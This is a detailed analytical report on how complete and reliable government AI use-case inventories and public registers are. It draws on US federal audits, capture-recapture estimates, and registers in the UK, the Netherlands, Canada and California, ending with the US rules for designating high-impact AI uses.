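By this estimate, the inventory is about 60% complete.

| | Found by contract search | Not found by contract search | Total |
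|---|---|---|---|
| On the inventory | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Not on the inventory | 20 | about 33 | about 53 |
| Total | 50 | about 83 | about 133 |

The auditor has to estimate how many uses both the inventory and the search missed. The search found 30 of the uses on the inventory and missed 50. It also found 20 uses that were not on the inventory. If it missed the same proportion of unlisted uses as listed ones, about 33 unlisted uses remain unfound. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

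Even if the assumption holds, the estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. A 95% range for the total would run from roughly 110 to 160 uses, so the inventory could be between about half and nearly three-quarters complete.

The assumption that the lists are independent is a bigger problem than chance, because the two lists usually depend on each other. A large system with a clear contract and a well-informed manager is likely to be on both, while an analyst's homemade model is likely to be on neither. Suppose the agency has another 67 uses that neither the inventory process nor the contract search could detect. The true total would be 200 and the inventory would be only 40% complete, but the auditor would still find 80 uses in the inventory, 50 in the contract search and 30 in both, and would still estimate a total of 133. The estimate would be too low because the lists share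 ten more entries than the 20 expected if they were independent (80 × 50 / 200).

Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If offices list the models they build but forget the ones they buy, a contract search will mostly find uses that are missing from the inventory, and the two lists will share too few entries. There is some reason to expect this at the IRS, where the omissions that GAO described were contracted tools. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If five of the 30 shared uses have different names on the two lists and the auditor fails to match them, the estimate rises from 133 to 160.

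An auditor could reduce these problems by choosing a second list compiled very differently from the first, such as one from interviews in randomly chosen offices. If the same uses are likely to be missing from both lists, the auditor could reasonably report the estimate as a probable minimum.

### What a sample can support

Suppose an auditor could choose 30 uses at random from all of an agency's AI uses, listed or not, and found every one on the inventory. This would be good evidence that the inventory was complete, but not proof. If a share *q* of all uses were missing, the chance of choosing 30 listed ones would be (1 − *q*)³⁰. This result would be unlikely if 10% of uses were missing, with a chance of about 4%, but the chance rises to about 21% if 5% were missing, which is too high to rule out a gap of that size.

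The usual limit at 95% confidence is the value of *q* for which the chance of finding none missing is exactly 5%, which here is 9.5%. Up to about 10% of uses could therefore still be missing, or around 90 in an agency with 1,000 uses. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need to check about 300 uses and find none missing.

Nobody has a complete list of AI uses for auditors to sample from. Under PCAOB guidance, every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected, but a sample drawn from the inventory excludes unlisted uses. One practical alternative is to choose offices at random and search each one thoroughly. However, 30 uses from one office are weaker evidence than 30 from different offices, because one manager may have listed them all. The result also covers only uses that the search can find.

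A hand-picked sample can't support such a percentage, whatever its size. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General chose its systems by judgment and stated that the results could not be projected to the rest of the inventory. Results from the eight high-stakes uses that inspectors chose at the Agriculture Department can't be projected either. Choosing by judgment is often the quickest way to find a problem, because auditors can look where they expect one. A single unlisted use proves that an inventory is incomplete, however the auditor found it. But if a hand-picked sample turns up no omissions, the auditor can't calculate how many might remain.

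Neither the Justice Department audit nor GAO's audit of the IRS estimates how many systems are unlisted. GAO notes that the true IRS figures "may slightly differ" from those in the inventory because of quality and completeness issues, but it gives no estimate to show that the difference is slight. GAO still judged the inventories reliable for describing how the IRS uses AI and reports that use. This is consistent with its guide, under which auditors decide whether data are reliable enough for a particular purpose, not whether they are free of errors. An inventory with gaps can show what kinds of AI an agency uses, but it is much weaker evidence of how many uses the agency has.

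## What audits found in United States federal inventories

Federal auditors have found blank or wrong fields in most of the AI inventories they have checked, and those who looked beyond the published lists found uses missing from them. The audits did not all test the same things:

| Agencies and date of audit | What the auditors did | Did they look for missing uses? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 civilian agencies, December 2023 | Compared entries with federal instructions | No, only for missing or wrong data in the entries |
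| Homeland Security, early 2025 | Reviewed AI governance, including which uses the department had reported and when | Yes, in the department's required reports |
| 11 agencies, July 2025 | Counted generative AI uses and checked for duplicates, errors and blanks | Only within the data that agencies had submitted |
| IRS, March 2026 | Checked fields and dates, compared some entries with technical documents, interviewed officials | Yes, through documents, related audits and interviews |
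| Small Business Administration, May 2026 | Checked whether the agency had published its yearly lists | In part |
| Agriculture, May 2026 | Examined the list and how the department compiled it | Yes, but they could not verify that it was complete |

### Errors in the entries

The 2023 audit is now mainly of historical interest. It covers lists for fiscal year 2022, when 20 of the 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses and the other three reported none. GAO found that only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information for every use, while the other 15 had missing or wrong data. Some lists omitted a use's stage of development or whether the agency could release the entry to the public, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Because GAO counted agencies rather than entries, an agency with one blank field would count the same as an agency with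 hundreds. The three agencies that reported no AI had no entries to check, so the audit did not test whether their reports were correct.

GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their lists, and none had satisfied the recommendation by mid-2024. The Department of Transportation had sent a list that followed an earlier year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its list but did not give GAO a copy. In July 2025, GAO revisited nine of the 15 agencies and reported that its recommendations to all nine were still open. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), GAO found in February 2026 that the latest inventory from Homeland Security, one of the nine, contained the required information.

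A list that was poor in 2022 may have improved even if the recommendation about it is still open. The reporting instructions changed in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so agencies had to meet new requirements before GAO had confirmed that they met the old ones. An agency can also answer every question without making its list informative. Homeland Security's list, for example, includes Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. When asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department answered that it had established sufficient monitoring protocols. According to EconoTimes, the entry includes no monitoring results and no performance rate.

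GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries of the IRS's June 2025 inventory, or about 42% of the roughly 149 entries. That total includes 14 paused and nine retired uses as well as the 126 active ones, because GAO also examined inactive entries for some of these problems.

More than a quarter of the uses in the IRS inventory had no stated benefit, but the IRS was still following OMB's 2024 guidance, which had a single field for both purpose and benefits. OMB has since separated the two. A more serious problem is that nearly 10% of entries did not give the use's status or its stage of development. Without these, the agency's AI governance team can't tell from the list whether a tool is already affecting taxpayers. At least 10% of entries left out a business unit that was involved. GAO found those omissions by comparing entries with technical documents, which it had for many but not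 all of the uses, so the true share may be higher. GAO also counted entries that it believed combined separate uses, though the IRS disputed that judgment.

Auditors can check an inventory entry only as far as the agency's own records allow. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, describes a review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) of how the IRS checks the data that goes into high-impact AI. Managers told TIGTA that staff had done the checks, but four of the five uses had no testing documentation. Staff may have run the tests, but if an inventory entry lists the data as tested, an auditor may have no evidence beyond what staff say. The unit responsible, which also produces the agency's AI inventory, acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve its decisions about risk. The IRS agreed to adopt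 standard procedures and said it had already done so.

### Missing and late uses

The inspector general of Homeland Security reported in early 2025 that the department had left 66 uses of AI out of mandatory reporting. They included a facial recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). By comparison, the department's full inventory, published in January 2026, had 238 uses. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports that the inspector general also found 13 uses that the department had documented at least a year after it should have reported them. Adding the two figures could count some uses twice, because the department could have left a use out of one report and also documented it late.

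According to EconoTimes, the department had the 66 uses on its internal inventory but excluded them from public reporting without a formal justification. It might have had good grounds for withholding some of them, so they are not necessarily all unlawful omissions. If the EconoTimes description is right, the 66 also leave out any AI unknown to the department's headquarters.

At the IRS, GAO found that even the internal inventory omitted the ID.me identity checks and the tools for building criminal cases. Criminal investigation officials said they planned to submit seven more AI uses. GAO learned of these gaps from documents, interviews and its own related audits, not from a search of the whole agency.

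GAO also found delays in adding uses to the IRS's internal inventory. Forty-three uses began before August 2022, when the IRS first published a list, but did not appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Another 27 entered the inventory several months after they began, and 11 took at least a year. The agency's 2025 policy requires staff to submit a use as soon as it begins, which usually means when managers approve resources for it, but many of these uses began before the policy existed. Officials also told GAO that some of the delay came from changing rules about which technologies to list.

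The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024. Hansen reports in *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* that officials believed they had no AI that qualified, although at least one reportable system was in use. The agency had an internal list in 2024 but did not release it. Its first public inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, all of which officials said were in early development.

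The result at the Department of Agriculture is harder to interpret. USDA OIG examined the department's 2024 inventory of 82 operational uses and concluded that it could not verify that the list was complete and accurate, because the department relied entirely on staff to report their own AI once a year. The inspectors did not name any missing uses, so the list could be nearly complete or have large gaps. They did find a serious gap in the department's system for tracking security assessments, which omitted the 73 uses without an authorization to operate and lacked required documents for two of the nine authorized uses.

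In response, the department said it would introduce an AI checklist for all IT purchases by June 30, 2026. Staff would have to confirm on the checklist that a use is in the inventory before the chief AI officer or a delegate approves the purchase. This should catch newly bought AI, but it would miss models that employees build with software they already have. It also would not reveal AI in a product the department bought earlier, unless the contract comes up for renewal.

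### Why the inventories had errors

These agencies relied on staff to report their AI, and they had no reliable way to check the answers. Agriculture sent out a request each year, most recently in September 2025, and the IRS sent agency-wide requests in October 2024 and August 2025. Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had no formal process to identify, review and validate the data it reported, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The Small Business Administration had no policies or procedures for its inventory and had lost some of the staff responsible for it. Its officials could not fully explain why it had never published earlier inventories.

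Many staff also did not know that the rules applied to their tools. The IRS's 2025 policy required an entry for all unclassified AI, but it did not mention contracted services or law enforcement. Neither did the agency's requests for entries or its presentations to staff. Criminal investigation officials also blamed OMB's 2024 instructions, which they found unclear about commercial tools. GAO could confirm the gap in the IRS policy by reading it, but the evidence that this gap caused the omissions is weaker, because it comes mostly from interviews with the people responsible for the missing entries. The IRS added rules on contracted and sensitive AI to its policy in February 2026, while GAO's draft report was with the agency for comment, so GAO narrowed its recommendation to the agency's communications with staff.

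Staff cuts made these problems worse at the IRS but do not explain them in general. The IRS suspended its quality reviews in early 2025. Each review had required a meeting with the staff responsible for an AI use, so a much smaller team could not easily continue them. But the errors GAO found at 15 agencies were in 2022 lists, and Homeland Security's inspector general had finished its audit before the 2025 cuts could have affected the results. GAO did not report how many IRS entries had problems before the reviews stopped, so there is no way to tell how many of the 62 the reviews would have caught.

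### How much of the growth is new use

The government-wide total rose from about 1,200 uses for fiscal year 2022 to 3,611 for 2025. The first total covers 20 large civilian agencies and the second covers 56 agencies of all sizes, so the increase does not mean that agencies tripled their use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) states that agencies "reportedly" more than doubled their use from 2023 to 2024, a suitable qualifier because these figures count what agencies reported.

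The inventories also include planned uses. Of the roughly 1,200 AI uses listed for 2022, only about 200 were in operation. In June 2025, 77 of the IRS's 126 active uses were still in development. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory had 315 entries but only 188 active uses, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

The clearest evidence of new activity is in generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. For its July 2025 report, GAO counted generative AI uses at 11 agencies by reading their inventory descriptions and asking them to confirm its classifications. The Department of Veterans Affairs did not reply in time, so GAO relied on its own classifications for that department. Across the 11 agencies, generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110. Generative AI accounted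 for 250 of the 539 added uses, or 46%. Few of those can be old systems that agencies had overlooked for years, since the tools became widely available only in late 2022. However, 159 of the 282 were still in planning, acquisition or development, so much of the increase was in projects rather than working tools.

Changes in the rules can raise or lower a total. The Department of Energy and NASA both reported fewer uses in 2024 than in 2023, and officials attributed the drop to clearer instructions on what counted as research and development. Without that change, the total for the 11 agencies would probably have risen by more than 539. The Small Business Administration went from no published uses to seven largely because it began publishing them.

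Late discovery is easiest to measure at the IRS because GAO had the dates when AI uses began and when they entered the inventory. The agency's count rose by 116, from ten in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Forty-three uses began before August 2022 but entered the internal inventory late, which could account for up to 37% of the increase. Some of the 43 may already have been among the first ten, which were on a public list that predated the internal inventory. If all ten were among the 43, late listing would account for 33 of the added uses, or 28%. Both percentages are approximate because the IRS also removed and split entries over those years.

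About two-thirds of the 126 uses began after May 2022, so most of the inventory's growth came from new uses, but that share varies by period. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the inventory grew from 107 uses to 126. In the same months, the IRS added ten contracted uses that already existed, equal to more than half of the net increase. The IRS had not yet sent out that year's agency-wide request for new entries, so some uses that began in early 2025 were probably still missing.

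These proportions may not hold elsewhere. Nextgov reports that the number of AI uses listed by ICE, part of the Department of Homeland Security, nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 51. Some of the increase came from new tools. ICE began using Mobile Fortify in May 2025, and FedScoop lists it among the additions to the January 2026 inventory. But the department had left some uses out of its earlier reports, including ICE's facial recognition, so some of the increase could be older tools reported late. To separate the two, an auditor would need to know when each use began and when it first appeared in the inventory.

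### What agencies may leave out

Some gaps in the public lists are lawful, since the rules exempt defense and intelligence and let civilian agencies leave out sensitive uses, most research and the details of everyday commercial AI. The IRS shows how much these exclusions can remove. Of its 126 active uses in June 2025, fewer than half were open to publication:

| How the IRS had marked the use | Number |
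|---|---|
| Sensitive | 46 |
| Research exempt from public reporting | 10 |
| Both sensitive and exempt research | 9 |
| Open to publication | 61 |
| Total | 126 |

Both kinds of exclusion have a reasonable purpose. The IRS may mark a use as sensitive if the entry would reveal how it enforces tax law, since a detailed description of a fraud model could help people avoid detection. The research exemption covered only work that had no approved agreement to move into operation and did not control or significantly influence decisions about anyone. A research model that began to significantly influence which taxpayers to audit would no longer qualify. GAO reported how the IRS had marked its entries but made no finding on whether each mark was correct.

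Even among the 61 publishable uses, only 25 appeared individually in the inventory that the Treasury Department published in January 2026. IRS officials told GAO that Treasury had withheld some of the other 36 and that the staff responsible for certain uses had asked to keep them out. A staff request alone is not one of the grounds OMB allows for leaving out a use, although the staff may have had a valid reason. Other uses may have ended in the meantime, since the IRS canceled or paused several AI projects during 2025.

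GAO then published much of the missing information itself in a supplement to its audit (GAO, 2026). The supplement gives details of 57 publishable uses from the IRS's internal inventory, more than twice the 25 that Treasury had listed individually. The details date from June 2025, so they may not reflect the IRS's current AI. Still, they show that secrecy does not explain most of the gap between the 61 publishable uses and the 25 published ones.

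The Justice Department says its inventory is incomplete because legal restrictions on sharing information require it to withhold some details. This is more honest than publishing a partial list without comment, but it does not show how much is missing. Agencies could publish the number of uses they withhold for each reason, as the table above does for the IRS, without describing any of them. An auditor with access to the internal list could then check a random sample of the withheld uses to see whether the reasons were valid. Homeland Security would first have to write down its reasons, because its inspector general found no formal justification for excluding the 66 uses.

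### Is a partial entry better than none?

IRS officials defended the bare entries in their inventory, telling GAO that even these made the governance team aware of the AI, which was enough for the team to meet OMB's requirements on time. When staff submit nothing, as with the unlisted tools in criminal investigation, people outside the unit may not know there is anything to review.

The defence is weaker for an inventory's other purposes. Once the IRS had corrected the wrong deployment dates that GAO found in 2024, it could prioritize some reviews and meet OMB's requirements. An entry with no date would not have helped it set those priorities. A name and a contact also don't show whether a tool affects taxpayers' rights.

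Agencies can also waste money when inventory entries lack detail. Two IRS units each built a tool to analyze the same tax form and find issues for audit. Officials in one unit said that if they had seen the other tool in an inventory, they could have considered building on it instead of creating their own. To do that, they would have needed to know what the tool did, which might not have been clear from its name alone. The IRS also had at least six tools for extracting data from paper tax forms, bought from different vendors across five units.

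Required fields might discourage IRS staff from reporting AI tools, but GAO's report contains no evidence about how many entries the agency would lose. The effect probably depends on how much information the IRS required. Someone who knows a tool's name and contact can usually also say whether it is in operation and what decisions it affects, and the governance team could use those two answers to decide which entries to follow up first. Staff could provide a full account of benefits and a list of every unit involved a few weeks later. The IRS's chief data and analytics officer, who oversees the governance team, agreed that stronger controls were a best practice.

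The defence also applies only to uses that the people compiling the inventory don't yet know about. Homeland Security already had the 66 uses on its internal list, and the Small Business Administration had an internal inventory in 2024 that it never released. Each agency could have published what it had or recorded a reason for withholding it, so neither had to choose between a partial entry and no entry.

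## Public AI registers in other countries and in US states

Some governments outside the US federal system list their AI in a public register, a website or dataset where public bodies describe the algorithms or AI systems they use. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Canada each have a national register, but the three follow different rules:

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
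| What belongs on it | Algorithms, including AI | Algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly | AI systems, except AI inside low-risk commercial products |
| Is publication required? | For high-impact AI, by a policy deadline of end-2025 | For departments and many other central bodies, by policy but not by law | The government committed to a register in its AI strategy |
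| Who supplies the entry | The organization using the algorithm | The organization using the tool | Federal bodies, with the Treasury Board Secretariat publishing the list |
| Outside scrutiny | Auditors compared it with a survey | Legislators criticized the number of records | Academics analyzed the entries |

Whether a system appears in a register can depend solely on the register's scope rules. Canada's register includes CANChat, a chatbot for government staff that several departments have adopted or adapted. A similar British chatbot would need no record if staff used it only for drafting. But the UK government's definition of an algorithmic tool also covers statistical models and complex algorithms that may not be AI, so some British records would not belong on a list limited to AI.

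### Making publication compulsory in the United Kingdom

The UK gives the clearest evidence on the effect of making a register mandatory, because its scheme began as voluntary and the government later required departments to use it. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in November 2021, is a template for describing a tool, and the government publishes the completed records online. According to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the requirement took effect in phases from March 2024. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months and about six in the two and a half years before that.

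The Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) describes the legal charity's own list, which had reached 55 automated tools by October 2023. Some were in defense and policing, where the standard might not have required a record, so the difference between this list and the government's doesn't measure how many records were missing. But it does show that researchers without access to government files could identify many more tools than the government had described.

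The UK's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for Parliament, published *Use of AI in Government* (2025) as a follow-up to the National Audit Office's March 2024 report on the subject. Of the 87 government bodies the auditors surveyed, 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it, but few public bodies were using the transparency standard. The committee found only 33 published records as of January 2025 and warned that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. It asked the responsible department to report on compliance within six months.

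Publication has since sped up. In July 2025, a minister reported over 70 records in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. Another minister's answer on Parallel Parliament, from November 2025, gave the total as "over 36". This figure is probably outdated, since the Government Digital Service had mentioned 36 recently published records in May.

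Publication rose from about one record every five months under the voluntary scheme to more than four a month in the year to May 2025. The most likely reason is that central departments were now required to publish, but a central team was also helping them write their records, legislators were asking questions, and departments were adopting more AI. Ten of those 36 recent records came from local councils and the governments of Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, which the requirement did not cover.

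The government also aimed to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March 2025. It met this target, but the target excluded the public bodies attached to departments and any tools that departments had failed to identify. There is also no government-wide total to compare with the 125 records. In February 2026, the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in operation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

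Murray also explained that the government enforces the standard through funding: a team that asks for money for an in-scope tool must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. This gives staff a reason to comply, which a yearly email asking for entries does not. However, like the purchasing checklist at the US Department of Agriculture, the requirement will miss tools that staff already have or build without new money.

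In *Around the world in AI regulation*, the Public Law Project argues for a legal duty to publish these records. A later government could drop a policy more easily than a statute. But a formal requirement achieves little if nobody knows who has failed to meet it. Australian agencies must publish a statement on how they use AI, but ADM+S, a research center on automated decision-making, calls this requirement "toothless" in *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*. It points out that agencies face no penalty for ignoring the rule and that no open central register tracks who has published a statement. It adds that many high-risk systems known to British civil society groups were still missing from the UK register.

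Scottish ministers have mandated a separate AI register that also covers systems still under development, according to the Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*. The public can therefore comment on a system before it goes live. But Scotland has no other central list of AI systems that an auditor could check the register against.

### What Dutch organizations told their auditor

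The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed government organizations directly rather than starting from the country's public Algorithm Register. It asked 70 organizations, chosen for their impact on citizens and businesses, to list the AI they were using, were testing or had tested in the past five years, and all of them replied. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register.

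The 5% figure exaggerates the gap. The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), gives the status of each system:

| Status | Systems |
|---|---|
| In use | 120 |
| Current experiment | 167 |
| Ended | 141 |
| Unknown | 5 |
| Total | 433 |

The register listed 22 of these systems. To measure how well it covered AI that affects people today, we can exclude the 141 systems that had ended. Even if all 22 were among the 120 in use, the register would have covered only 18% of the systems in use.

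Not every system had to be in the register, and the 2025 deadline for high-impact AI was still more than a year away. But the organizations rated 30 of their current systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so at least eight high-risk systems were missing from the 22 in the register. Some of those eight may still have been experiments. The survey can't show whether organizations later met the deadline.

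The Court of Audit also asked organizations whether they had assessed the risks of their 287 current systems. They said they had for 132 (46%), had not for 81, and did not know for 74. Some said a system was at too early a stage to assess, which is reasonable for an experiment but not for a system already affecting people. About a third of the high-risk systems had no assessment.

All these figures come from the organizations themselves. The auditors followed up on blank columns, but they did not test whether the lists were complete or correct, or examine the content of the risk assessments. The survey also left out military and national security AI, and civil servants' use of chatbots through personal accounts. One organization told the auditors it could be acquiring AI from suppliers without knowing it. The true total is therefore probably higher than 433.

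The risk ratings are less reliable than the count. High-risk systems will have to meet strict requirements, which gives organizations an incentive to choose a lower category. They rated 155 of the 287 systems as minimal risk. Three organizations with systems for comparing fingerprints put them in three different categories. They may have been using the systems for different purposes, which can justify different ratings, but the auditors did not determine whether this was the reason. If a register requires organizations to list only high-impact systems, an organization that rates its system too low can also leave it off the register.

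### A long list in Canada and an empty one in California

Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 systems on it and found that they came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organizations. Many of the others may be small bodies with no AI, or may use only low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, which the register excludes (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Some may not have reported what they use. The researchers worked only from the register, so they could not tell these possibilities apart.

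Scassa's *Canada's proposed AI Register* explains that the Canadian government published a first version of the register for a consultation that ran until March 31, 2026, and did not intend its form or content to be final. The Open Government Partnership's *Publish a Government of Canada Artificial Intelligence (AI) Register* lists an independent review of the government's commitment as pending.

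Restricting an inventory to high-risk systems can leave it empty, as happened in California. A 2023 state law, Assembly Bill 302, requires the Department of Technology to inventory the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use. The news site CalMatters reported in 2025 that the department had asked nearly 200 state bodies and none had reported one. Yet the state's prison system uses scores that estimate how likely people are to reoffend.

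The likely reason is the law's definition combined with self-reporting by agencies. The law applies to systems that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those about housing, employment or criminal justice. An agency can conclude that a score is only background information for its staff and answer "none", and the department relies on that. A result of zero could mean that the state has no such systems or that agencies read the definition narrowly. Because the inventory covers only high-risk systems, it has no lower-risk entries that a reader could check for mistakes.

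### Which rules produce fuller lists

The totals can't be used to rank these registers because they cover different kinds of software and different parts of government at different dates. They also include systems at different stages. Only 39% of Canada's 409 systems, about 160, were in production. The Dutch organizations reported 120 systems in use. The UK has 125 records, and its requirement applies to tools that organizations are currently using. The three figures are therefore fairly close when only systems in use are compared.

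A long register can also be less complete than a short one. For example, if 150 tools were in scope in the UK and 1,000 AI systems in Canada, the UK's 125 records would cover 83% of its total and Canada's 409 entries would cover 41%. These totals are hypothetical because no government has a reliable count of the systems in scope.

Comparisons within a country are more informative. In the UK, the number of records grew much faster after publication became compulsory, while the template stayed broadly the same. In the Netherlands, an auditor wrote to 70 organizations and learned of nearly 20 times as many systems as they had put in the register. Much of that difference arose because the auditor asked about more, including past experiments. Organizations may also tell an auditor about systems that they would rather not describe in public. Still, all 70 had to answer, even if they had no AI,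 so a missing reply could not be mistaken for a report of no systems.

The evidence therefore favors requiring every organization to reply, even if it has nothing to report, and making something it needs, such as funding, depend on the reply. It also favors asking about all AI systems first and sorting them by importance afterward. If organizations report only the systems they consider significant, nobody else sees the ones they left out. The public register could still be shorter, as long as auditors can see the full one.

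A record in the British register must include much more than a system's name and purpose, and writing one for every spell checker would delay the records that people need. But one line for each minor system would let someone question the decision not to publish more about it.

### Do registers inform people or reassure them?

Supporters believe that publishing information early can prevent harm. *Designing transparency for government AI* gives the example of an algorithm that unfairly favored private schools when it estimated British students' grades in 2020, after the pandemic had canceled exams. Another example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which generated false debts for people on benefits. According to the article, secrecy made such controversies worse, and officials could have reduced some of the harm by sharing information and working with the public before deployment. Outside experts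 might then have found the faults in time to fix them.

A register can also tell people something specific about how the government treats them. One British record describes a tool that helps decide which garages inspectors should visit to check their vehicle safety tests. A garage owner who might not otherwise know that an algorithm influences these visits can read the record and ask what data the tool uses.

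Das and colleagues are more critical. They compared the 409 Canadian entries with a framework for studying algorithms in public services, which covers the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it and the judgment of the staff who use it. The entries often described what a system could do and how much time it would save, but rarely explained how staff learned to use it, what errors it made or when a person should overrule it. About a quarter of the entries did not specify the system's data. The researchers conclude that such a register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see that a system exists but learn little that would help them challenge it.

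One example is a system that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers. Its entry describes automatic verification "when certain criteria are met" but omits how the system handles poor images or new kinds of fraud. An applicant whose genuine document fails the check could not tell from the entry whether such failures are common.

The finding that 86% of the systems are for internal use can also mislead, because systems used inside government can still affect the public. The Canada Border Services Agency has a system that flags high-risk travelers and goods, and it draws on 28 banks of personal information, the most of any system in the register. Even if its users are border officers, its mistakes affect travelers.

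The study is good evidence of what the entries leave out, but weaker evidence that readers find them reassuring, because the researchers analyzed the text and did not ask readers about it. The coding also required judgment. One researcher did the initial coding, and the team settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often independent coders would agree. An entry that omits staff training doesn't show that staff had none, since the template may not have included a question about it.

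Supporters have not shown that readers benefit either. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that the UK government evaluated in March 2026 whether its records improve public understanding and trust. It mentions "insights" but does not report whether understanding or trust rose. Trust is also a doubtful measure, because a register that revealed a badly designed benefits algorithm would be serving its purpose even though people who read about it would probably trust the government less.

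It would be more useful to test whether people affected by a system can find its entry, understand what the system did and get a wrong decision corrected. Canada could make this easier by adding fields for known errors, the role of staff and the route of appeal. Adding fields would not guarantee useful answers, though. The US Department of Homeland Security, for example, described its monitoring of a facial recognition app only as sufficient. Even from a detailed entry, people can't learn whether the system was used in their own case. The agency would have to tell them in its decision letter.

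## How agencies decide that a use is high-impact

US agencies have to list most of their AI, but the strictest controls apply only to uses that the agency itself labels high-impact. If an agency wrongly leaves that label off a tool that affects people's liberty, the tool can appear in the inventory with no testing, risk assessment or route of appeal.

### The test and the safeguards

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The effect can be on civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to jobs, credit, housing and government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure and public safety; or strategic assets such as classified information. A use must meet both parts of this definition. A chatbot that picks the color of a brochure isn't high-impact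 because nothing significant depends on the choice, and neither is a spell checker that an officer runs on an arrest warrant, because the arrest doesn't depend on its output. M-25-21 does not define "principal basis", so agencies have to judge how much a decision must depend on the output.

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, hiring, decisions on benefits and the detection of fraud against government services. The law enforcement uses on the list include face recognition, social media monitoring and tracking people's location, but the list does not cover all police software. According to Nextgov, Homeland Security labeled 35 of its 86 law enforcement uses high-impact for 2025.

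An agency can overturn the presumption that a listed use is high-impact. An official who concludes that the use does not meet the definition must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision and its reasons, as far as law and policy allow. The list also covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". Read literally, this wording lets an agency avoid the presumption by denying that an output is a principal basis.

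The label triggers seven safeguards:

| Safeguard | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for realistic conditions; without access to the model, query the service and examine its outputs |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; have an uninvolved colleague review it; have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Look for falling performance and harm, including after changes to the system or its use |
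| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output of the particular system |
| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and add a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeal | Give affected people a timely human review, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these safeguards, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, but agencies should still apply the safeguards where feasible. The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular use after finding in writing that applying it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that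 it is still valid.

Much of this comes from OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which M-25-21 replaced in 2025. The 2024 memorandum had separate labels for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. M-25-21 replaced them with a single high-impact category, as the consulting firm ML Strategies (2025) noted. M-25-21 also dropped the duties to notify people when AI led to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them choose a human alternative.

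The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had practice before 2025 with rules for AI uses that affect rights or safety. In December 2024, DHS (2024) reported 39 such uses, 29 of them deployed. By its own count, 24 of the 29 already met the safeguards, and OMB had approved short extensions for the other five.

### Mobile Fortify and ELITE

The inventory that DHS published in January 2026 listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 were in a category on OMB's list, but DHS determined that they were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS therefore exempted nearly half of the 97 uses that it had labeled or presumed high-impact.

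Mobile Fortify kept the high-impact label. An officer uses the app to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems compare it with government records and return possible matches. DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, the January entry from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), gives a start date of May 20, 2025, but lists the testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, fail-safe and appeal process all as "in-progress". ICE had been using the app for eight months without finishing any of them.

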